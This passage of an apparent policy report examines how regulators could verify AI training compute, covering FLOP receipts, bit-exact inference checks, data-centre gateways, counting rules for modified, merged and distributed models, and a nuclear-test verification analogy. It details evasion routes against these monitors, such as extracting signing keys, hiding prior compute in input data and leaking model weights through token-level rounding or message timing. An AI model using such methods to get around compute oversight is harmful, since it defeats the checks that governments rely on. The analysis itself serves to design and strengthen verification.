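| B receives A's result and performs 3 | A 4, B 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C receives results from A and B and performs 2 | A 4, B 3, C 2 | 9 | 13 |
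| A performs 1 more and receives C's result | A 5, B 3, C 2 | 10 | 18 |

The three chips performed 10 units in all, which matches the log. The running total goes wrong in the third step, where C receives A's first 4 units twice, once directly and once through B. In the last step, A's own entry is 5 and the incoming one is 4, so A's processor keeps the 5.

Each chip's entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. In very large clusters, some processors could summarise the entries of a whole group. If a chip sends a result while it is still calculating, the log must include an allowance for the operations still to come. This adds a fixed error that does not accumulate.

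### Data from outside

All three chips start with empty memory because the operator switches them off and on before the session. But they need training data from outside, and a developer could hide earlier work in it. The developer might already have spent 6 units of compute on other chips, saved the resulting weights and loaded them into chip A as "training data". The true total would then be 16 units, but the log would still show 10.

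Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor record the size and hash of everything that enters. An auditor can later ask for the file that matches a hash and check where it came from. Text written by people adds nothing to the compute count. If the file contains weights from an earlier session, the developer must also show that session's log, and the auditor combines the two logs without counting any chip's work twice. The system could allow small amounts of unexplained data if it keeps a running total.

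The alternative is a compulsory delay, in which the system would accept outside data only if its hash had existed for some time, for example in a public blockchain. If the chips stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 in ten stages. A delay is cheaper than an audit, but it only slows the developer and does not add the missing operations to the count.

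### How exact and how secure the receipts would be

The log adds up the chips' figures exactly, but each chip's figure may be wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this figure from hardware counters, the program code or power use, but do not choose one. The choice matters because energy use per operation can vary about 25-fold on a single type of chip.

The log can also miss work whose results a chip never sends. Suppose ten chips each generate ten training examples, every chip checks its own examples, and only one chip has any good enough to send. The final log then contains only that chip's work, although the European Commission's guidelines count the compute for all 100 examples. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception in a footnote.

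The main attraction of receipts for a regulator is privacy. The guarantee processors could combine them into a certificate showing only that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP. An operator could also add up the receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and compare the total with the data centre's capacity. Any shortfall would be unaccounted compute, so the same hardware could help find undeclared runs.

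All of this depends on the enclosure and on the secret key with which each processor signs. A developer that extracts a key can forge receipts. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best enclosures available today. MIRI says manufacturers did not design the chips' existing protection to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. Both sides of a treaty would also have to be sure that nobody had built a back door into the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and letting each side inspect random samples.

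The counting itself causes little slowdown, but the processors also have to encrypt the traffic between chips. By the paper's rough estimate, encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

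When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, there was a prototype that measured power, but nothing yet produced these receipts. They estimated that an outside group with $10 million to $100 million could have a version ready for use in two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. If manufacturers had to build the system into new chips, it would take roughly four to eight years before those chips replaced the old ones in leading AI projects.

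Software offers a quicker but weaker substitute. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on signed records of the code and data that a developer loads for training, using security features in existing processors. Such records make it harder to produce a false account, but a developer could still run other software and leave that work out, and a skilled attacker with physical access to the machines could probably get around them.

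### Repeating a calculation exactly

Re-running work is a much stronger check if the result has to match to the last digit. Engineers long regarded this as impractical because the same model can give slightly different numbers from run to run. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 twice to 1,000 gets 1,000, because each addition rounds back down. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 0.8 to 1,000, it gets 1,001. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests a chip processes together.

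A developer can explain away any mismatch as one of these rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that for inference the differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results when they used the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work between chips. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software let parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

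Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers. For one type of layer in a small language model, it reproduced every intermediate number from four types of chip, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million numbers compared for a text of 4,000 tokens. An inspector would therefore not need the same chips as the developer.

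The developer would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is divided, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per forward pass. Developers would not have to slow their software down, whereas an earlier method that forced identical results for every batch size reduced throughput by about 20 percent.

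An inspector can again work with a sample. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Checking that many answers of typical length takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could do this in a day, even allowing for ten times as much computation to imitate the chips.

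Exact reproduction shows that declared work took place as described, though it does not count operations. If a developer says it spent half its chip time answering customers, an inspector can try to reproduce a sample of those answers, then calculate the compute used for all of them from the model's size and the number of tokens. The same test could confirm how many synthetic training examples a model generated, which matters under the European rules.

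Rounding can sometimes reveal undeclared work too. If a developer reports eight requests in a batch but processes ten, the last digits of the answers may change. But this trace is unreliable. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Newer software that gives the same result for every batch size removes the trace, so a treaty might have to forbid such software on monitored chips.

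Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. The backward pass in training often uses the kind of unordered addition that made some of the compressed models unpredictable. Some leading developers already prefer ordered addition because it makes training easier to debug and repeat. If exact reproduction also worked for training, inspectors using Shavit's design would no longer have to accept small differences when they re-run a segment.

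Another way to get identical results is to avoid rounding differences altogether. Whole numbers add up to the same sum in any order, as long as the computer has enough digits for the total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that runs models entirely on whole numbers and gives the same bits on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip. In one test, its outline of an object in an image matched the floating-point version's in all 65,536 pixels, although the underlying numbers differed slightly. The paper compares the software's speed only with a slow version of itself, so its speed relative to normal inference is unknown. The method would also raise a legal question in Europe, because the AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

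### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

The methods so far examine what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring every cable that connects a data centre with the outside world. A gateway on these cables hashes all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer stores the data. If the inspectors ask about a hash, the developer has to load the matching data into a separate secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs.

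A developer could smuggle information past such a check, for example in unused fields of the network messages or in the timing between them. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites the unused fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals to check.

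The gateway could supply a complete list of outside data for the receipts in Petrie and Aarne's design, although it does not measure compute itself. It would also make an undeclared run less useful, because the developer would have trouble getting a secretly trained model out of the data centre. The developer could still use the model inside the data centre and send out short results, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend combining the gateway with checks on what the chips do.

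The largest remaining gap is in the answers the model sends to customers. If inspectors have to tolerate rounding differences, a developer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reproduction would largely close this gap, so the two proposals are much more useful together than separately.

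The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave the site. Inspectors would have to search the site for hidden radio links and watch for signals in the power lines, a problem the paper does not try to solve. The developer would keep its data secret but would have to store all of it for as long as the agreement requires. Customers would notice little difference, because the fixed schedule delays messages by only 10 to 100 milliseconds.

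Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in June 2026. A simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built devices that clean up network messages at full speed, so the speed gap is probably not a fundamental obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

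### Which operations an exact count includes

Even a perfect record of compute would not show whether a model is above a legal threshold, because definitions differ on which compute counts. For the invented developer from the earlier examples, a log that traces everything back to random starting values would include the training of the older model that wrote the private examples. The total would be at least 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, as under Casper and colleagues' definition, compared with 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's and 9 × 10^24 under that of the experts who advised it. Chips that used the full log to enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP would block a model that the experts' definition would allow.

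Each entry in Petrie and Aarne's log contains only a source and an amount, not what the operation was for, so a regulator could not subtract the excluded work from the log alone. The short certificate that protects the developer's secrets contains even less. Shavit's transcripts include the code and the data, so an inspector could use them to recalculate the total under any definition.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a fuller record, in which the developer declares every operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of each result. This could distinguish recomputed activations from ordinary training. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the record would grow by about a gigabyte per second, and they expect the language and the checking system alone to take around 20 person-years to develop. Even then, the record would show that a chip was running a model, but not whether the developer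 was testing the model or using it to write training data. Of these two uses, only writing training data counts under the Commission's guidelines.

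## Splitting a run over time, models or sites

Compute thresholds apply to a model, so a regulator has to know what counts as one model. Developers rarely train a model in one uninterrupted run. They go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, and train it further. They modify models that other companies have released, merge several models into one, and sometimes spread a run over data centres hundreds of kilometres apart. A badly written rule will leave some of this work out of the total. A regulator can also miss work because it doesn't know the hardware exists, and no definition can prevent that.

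### Training that continues after release

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life cycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. The life cycle includes everything the provider or its contractors later do to the model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as merging and distillation make it hard to distinguish one model from the next.

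Suppose a provider releases a model with a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP every month. After ten months the total reaches 10^25. Giving each update a new name doesn't change the total. Starting a fresh pre-training run from the old parameters doesn't reset it either, because the provider must include the compute behind any existing parameters it builds on.

The better reading of Recital 111 of the AI Act seems to be that training for updates after a model's first release also counts, since otherwise a company could release a half-trained model and leave the rest of the training out of the count. A provider might object that the recital mentions only work that improves a model before deployment, but the Commission could answer that each update is a new deployment and that the training for it came first.

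It is less clear when such a provider should notify. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider notify when it commits to a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period, but they do not specify the period's length. If it were a year, the provider in the example would notify as soon as it adopted the plan. If it were six months, the provider would notify four months later, when its total compute had reached 8.8 × 10^24.

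### When another company changes the model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have released, and the European Commission does not want to treat all of them as providers. A company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. It made the test proportional because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large today.

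A chain of smaller modifications can get past this test. In the following example, company A trains and releases a model, and three other companies then train it further, one after another.

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of A's model | Share of the model it received | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 × 10^24 | | | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| B | 1.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 32% | 7.9 × 10^24 |
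| C | 1.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 24% | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| D | 1.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 19% | 1.17 × 10^25 |

D's version is 17 percent above the European threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk applies to it. But none of the four has to notify the Commission on the compute test, because A stopped at 6 × 10^24 and B, C and D each stayed below the one-third figure. The Commission could still act if it found out about the chain, because the one-third figure is only a guide and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

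The guidelines also do not specify whether the "original" model is the one a company received or the first in the chain. Suppose B adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to A's model, and C then adds 2.34 × 10^24. Each has added 30 percent to the compute of the model it received, and the total is 1.01 × 10^25. Compared with A's model, C's addition is 39 percent, which would make C a provider.

A better rule would add up all the modifications so far and compare the total with the first model. In the table, C would then be at 63 percent and D at 95 percent, so D would be the provider of a model above 10^25 and would have to notify. Erben and colleagues would get a similar result by requiring a notice, when work passes from one company to another, once it is reasonably certain that the original training and the later additions will together exceed the threshold. California's law adds a developer's modifications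 to the original run and has no one-third test, but it leaves open whether D must also count what B and C did.

Under any of these rules, D needs the earlier figures. But a company that stays below one third is not a provider and has no duty under the AI Act to document its compute, so B and C may have no records to pass on. If a modifier neither knows the original total nor can estimate it, the Commission provides a fallback of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For A's model, the fallback is 3.3 × 10^22, or about half a percent of the true total, so a modifier without information becomes a provider after using very little compute. The fallback also jumps by a factor of 100 at the threshold, even though an original model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP hardly differs from one of 1.1 × 10^25.

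The Commission's test has another gap when the original model is below 10^25 FLOP, because only compute that directly updates the parameters then counts towards the one-third threshold. If A's model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company could use 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further and another 10^24 to write private examples for that training. The company's share would be 25 percent under the test, but 42 percent if all of its compute counted.

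A missing entry in such a chain does more harm than an imprecise one. If each of the four figures in the table is off by 30 percent and the errors are independent, the sum will typically be off by about 18 percent. If D doesn't know about B's contribution, D's total drops to 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, even if every other figure is exact. Requiring each company to pass on a running total with the model, however small its own addition, would solve most of this problem with little effort.

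### Models built from other models

The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average their corresponding parameters. This takes almost no compute, and the result can combine some of the strengths of both. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must include the compute that went into all the merged parameters in the new model's total, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

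Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute of merged models, but would count a shared base only once. Developers often average several versions of one base model, or several checkpoints from a single run. Each checkpoint's total includes the compute used to reach the previous one, so adding the full totals would count the same operations many times.

The experts recommend counting only the largest part when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, using each as a sub-network.

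| How the developer combines models | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averages two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Averages three versions of one base (5 × 10^24 for the base, 1 × 10^24 for each version) | 8 × 10^24, if the base counts once | 8 × 10^24 |
| Builds a mixture of experts from ten separately trained models of 8 × 10^24 each | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
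| Keeps ten such models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one | No specific rule | 8 × 10^24 for each model, with no sum |

In the third row, the two answers differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that such a mixture mostly combines existing abilities and rarely creates new ones. They also worry that counting all the compute could discourage useful techniques, because merged models do not improve in proportion to the compute behind them. But they admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence of this and suggest that regulators reconsider if it appears. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a developer who has to report only the largest part has little reason to keep figures for the others.

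Their advice is also inconsistent, because the number of operations doesn't depend on whether a model processes text or images. They would add the two totals if a developer fused a text model with a separately trained image model, but count only the larger if it fused two text models into a mixture of experts.

The Commission's sum is the safer rule, provided that each operation counts only once. If a mixture starts from ten copies of one model, that model's training would count once, but if it starts from ten separately trained models, the training of all ten would count. The sum will sometimes put a mediocre model above the threshold, but its provider can contest the classification. Under the largest-part rule, a capable model can stay below the threshold and no one has to explain why.

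### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary training, each chip works on part of a batch, and after every batch the chips exchange their proposed changes to the parameters. This takes links of hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than many home connections. Low-communication training makes the exchange much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
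2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends a compressed version of the difference.
4. All sites apply the average difference to the common starting point and continue from the result.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to train a 72.7-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system checked and rewarded contributions. Participants trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, between exchanges and compressed the differences more than 146-fold. It was the largest run of this kind when the report appeared in March 2026. *Agora* (2026) describes a later run that was also open to anyone but much smaller. The table gives training compute by the usual rule of six operations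 per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Invited participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all |
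| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 |

Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European compute threshold and one two-hundredth of the American one, but almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow.

The participants in Pluralis-8B mostly used consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, they averaged about 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly what 19 H100s would deliver at 40 percent of peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 42 years. The model's prediction errors stayed close to those of a centrally trained reference, which shows that distributed training can work on unreliable home hardware, though not that such hardware can produce a frontier model.

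### What distribution costs

Chips at separate sites lose time waiting for each other. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing, with 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82 percent, although its participants exchanged results less often.

Fast dedicated links also keep the loss of speed small for very large models. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with about the same number of chips. The company was testing its own software and did not measure the quality of a finished model.

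In addition to the loss of speed, copies that train separately drift in different directions, and their average improves more slowly than a single model would. On standard tests, Covenant-72B was about level with Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, despite being trained on only about half as many tokens. That is encouraging for the method, but Lidin and colleagues warn that the training data and recipes differed. A good result with at most 20 copies is also weak evidence of how well the method would work with hundreds.

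In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated larger runs and found that developers could exceed the existing thresholds on hardware below every proposed registration limit, though this would cost much more than training in one data centre. MIRI calls these costs unappealing but not prohibitive for someone with a strong incentive to develop frontier AI.

The simulation goes far beyond any published experiment. Rahman set its main efficiency factors from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, but the conclusions cover models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Averaging many copies causes the largest loss in most of the simulated runs. It leaves 15 to 90 percent of the compute effective and is also the factor with the least large-scale evidence.

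Some of the simulation's assumptions probably make distributed training look too easy. It assumes that developers have as much good training data as they want, that they can keep a run going for years, and that all sites finish their work on time. Other assumptions are cautious. For example, Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman built the first version of the simulation, achieved much stronger compression than the simulation assumed. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

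Covenant-72B supports the finding less than its size suggests, because its participants were not below the strictest proposed limit. That is the registration limit in MIRI's treaty, which is the equivalent of 16 H100s, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, with a combined peak speed of about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. INTELLECT-1's participants were below the limit, with eight H100s each, but that run used only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be more than 160 times larger. The simulation could still be right, but nobody has published a run that comes close to testing it.

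Rahman's figures also differ from a legal total because the simulation subtracts the compute lost to distribution before comparing a run with a threshold, and the laws do not. If distribution wastes half the compute, a run that Rahman counts as 10^25 FLOP has performed 2 × 10^25 operations. A distributed model would therefore pass a legal threshold earlier, and with weaker capabilities, than one trained in a single data centre.

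### Adding up by model

A rule for declared runs only has to count all of a model's training compute, wherever it is performed. The European threshold already works this way because it applies to the model's total. If 20 sites each perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP for one model, the total is 10^25 FLOP. The architecture-based formula gives the same total if the developer includes the tokens from every site.

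The rule also has to make someone responsible for calculating the total. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then releases it, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though sometimes the consortium itself may be the provider. The participants then need to send their records to the coordinator. A project with hundreds of volunteers would have to make this a condition of joining.

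Open projects may discard some of the work that participants submit, which complicates the compute count. In each round of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted work, but the system used contributions from only 16.9, leaving out the rest for reasons such as failed checks. If all participants did similar amounts of work, a count based on all the chips used would be about 44 percent higher than a count of the work that entered the model. The Commission counts compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, but it has no specific rule for discarded parameter updates. Its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving discarded updates out.

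Cloud records also need to be combined. Erben and colleagues note that a provider could escape oversight by dividing a run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid a report. Banking regulators respond by adding up a customer's deposits, and an AI regulator could likewise combine records by customer and by model. The cloud companies would then have to identify customers in the same way, including customers with a common owner. The FLOP receipts that Petrie and Aarne propose would make it easier to add up the compute.

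If the records are complete, having many sites need not make the total less accurate. If each of the 20 sites' figures is off by 30 percent and the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by only about 7 percent. If all the sites assume the same wrong utilisation, the errors don't cancel, but the total is still off by no more than 30 percent. Missing sites, however, always make the total too low, however precisely the others are measured. An inspector who knows of only 16 of the 20 will arrive at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, even with perfect instruments at all 16.

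### Registration by speed and memory

A regulator needs to know about the hardware to find undeclared runs. The 2023 American executive order required reporting of clusters with fast internal links and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. MIRI's treaty would set the limit about 6,300 times lower. It defines a cluster as chips that share a location, have fast links between them, or work together over any network, so a distributed cluster counts as one cluster. But enforcement depends on seeing the hardware at the other sites because, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

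MIRI has therefore proposed a limit on memory as well as speed. In the usual form of low-communication training, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. Because some chips have more memory relative to their speed than others, a limit on speed alone can miss a slow site that can hold a large model. Under the new definition, owners would have to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips.

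A developer who stayed below both limits would have to either train a smaller model on far more data than is sensible for its size or divide each copy of the model between sites, which requires much more communication. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would require about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and add roughly 50 percent to the cost of an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP. In its earlier article, MIRI wrote that the cost of frontier-scale training would nearly double. Both figures come from the simulation, so they share its uncertainties. These increases would not make such a run impossible, but more sites mean more purchases and more people who know about it.

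Rahman expects the change to burden few others, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of this memory. But by the chip specifications Rahman lists, eight chips of the newer B200 generation already exceed both limits, so an ordinary research group with a single modern server would have to register it. A fixed limit will cover more small users with every generation of chips. If regulators raise the limit to exempt these users, they will also allow larger undeclared sites.

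### Chip registries and limits on links

A registry of individual chips depends less on how owners arrange them. Owners would report when they acquire a chip, pass it on or scrap it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They expected distributed training to let many data centres work as one, and they noted that AI chips come from few manufacturers, which makes the supply chain easier to monitor.

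Distributing a run makes it less efficient, so it needs more chips, and this makes a chip registry more useful. Rahman rates a registry with location checks among the most effective measures. In these checks, a chip responds to signals from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Current chips don't have this function, and manufacturers can't add it to many of them. Inspectors would have to find existing chips by other means, so MIRI's treaty would begin with a search for as many of them as possible. Any chip missed at the start could stay in use for years, and Shavit's theorem on spreading a run over more chips would not apply to it.

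Limits on communication between chips now look less promising than they did. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it especially promising to restrict the data flowing in and out of groups of chips, so that the chips could answer text questions but not efficiently join a larger training run. Low-communication methods have since reduced how much data chips must exchange during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that restrictions on networking are "increasingly questionable" for this reason. Such restrictions might still help in a data centre that inspectors already monitor, if the limit is low enough. Rahman advises against general limits on internet speed because they would do little to stop a government and would burden everyone else.

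The same work reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and governing it would require control over all such computing. The published runs don't support that conclusion yet. Covenant-72B depended on specialised AI chips, and the hundreds of consumer machines used for Pluralis-8B supplied little compute. As long as large runs need many thousands of specialised chips, a regulator can concentrate on those. The objection would be much stronger if ordinary computers could handle such runs.

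### Inspections and whistleblower rewards

Inspecting a suspected site at short notice can produce evidence about other sites, because its equipment and records may show where it sent its results. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue when a site drops out. MIRI's treaty would also allow random inspections. Neither kind of inspection works well without a registry or a tip, because small sites can be almost anywhere.

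Tips become more likely as the number of sites grows, because more people have to buy, install and repair the machines. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 percent with 10 people and over 99 percent with 500. In reality the chances are not independent, because a shared threat or loyalty can keep a whole workforce quiet. Many technicians also may not know what the machines are for.

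Rewards could help overcome that silence. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, which could begin without any change to existing hardware. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but of little use against a state, which can put its own people at the sites and punish anyone who talks. Against states, Rahman rates registries, memory limits and inspections "medium", and would combine them with ordinary intelligence work, such as tracing large purchases of chips.

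## Historical cases: limits on nuclear tests and accounting for plutonium

Rival governments have had to check quantities near an agreed limit before. From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to determine whether the other's underground nuclear tests stayed below 150 kilotons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly check that no civilian plant has lost enough plutonium for a bomb. In both cases the measurement error could be larger than the amount in dispute.

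### Estimating yield from seismic waves

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, forbids underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for peaceful nuclear explosions. Neither country ratified the treaties at first, but both promised to observe the limit.

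An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, which seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), explained for the US Congress how seismologists turned these recordings into a yield. They first calculated a magnitude. For P waves, the compression waves that arrive first, the formula is

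magnitude = log(A/T) + B

where A is the size of the largest early wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They averaged the magnitudes from many stations and found the yield from a second formula:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The bias correction was needed because the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced P waves about twice as large as one of the same yield in Nevada, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude.

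Near 150 kilotons, magnitude rises by less than one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, so leaving out a correction of 0.35 magnitude units would multiply the estimated yield by at least 2.2. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of 336 kilotons or more. The US government increased its correction several times as the evidence grew. Until the late 1980s, most of that evidence was indirect, such as comparisons between P waves and surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock.

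### What a factor of two meant

American officials usually put the uncertainty in estimates of a Soviet test's yield at a factor of two. By the convention of the time, this meant the true yield had a 95 percent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could already estimate yields more precisely than that.

| Method | Uncertainty | 95% range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
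|---|---|---|
| Official practice in the mid-1980s | Factor of 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several types of wave combined | Factor of about 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| The same, at a calibrated test site | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

If three methods are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Combining them does not reduce an error that all three share, such as a wrong bias correction. The two estimates of training compute can also share an error when a developer derives the utilisation figure from the architecture.

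In early 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below. If the errors were random, the chance of two such tests both doing so was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. The Soviet Union also had to consider that a 300-kiloton test could just as easily register as 450. Only a systematic error that made every yield look too small could help a cheater.

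That argument from nuclear testing applies to compute only when a regulator or another outsider does the measuring. Soviet test directors did not know what American seismometers would show. An AI developer makes its own estimates, and under the European rules it can look at both figures before choosing the lower one, so it can exploit even a random error.

Random error can also make a country that obeys the limit appear to break it. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the other side measured them to within a factor of two, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate would be 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely.

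### The accusations of 1987

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. People who suspected cheating argued mainly that some Soviet tests had produced larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty.

The first argument depended on the bias correction. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Unless the United States was also violating the limit, the method was producing false alarms, and the Soviet results were no better evidence of violations than the American ones.

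Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and others estimated the yields of the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone, they got yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. The average fell to 150 when they included surface waves, which were available for two of the six. But they had chosen a correction of 0.35 because it made the P waves consistent with the surface waves, so the agreement between the two was not independent evidence. If the correct value had been 0.25, the P-wave average would have been at least 192 kilotons.

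Yields might also have increased for an innocent reason, if the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, studied the whole pattern of Soviet tests and concluded that it was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. This was better evidence than any single estimate, because random errors tend to cancel out over many tests. A regulator could similarly look at a developer's reports over several years. If the developer reported most of its models as just below the threshold, that would justify an audit, though it would not prove any one report false.

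### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The most direct way to determine the bias was to measure explosions at the Soviet site by another method. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each country's scientists measure a test at the other's site, and the two countries did so in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to the treaty's ratification.

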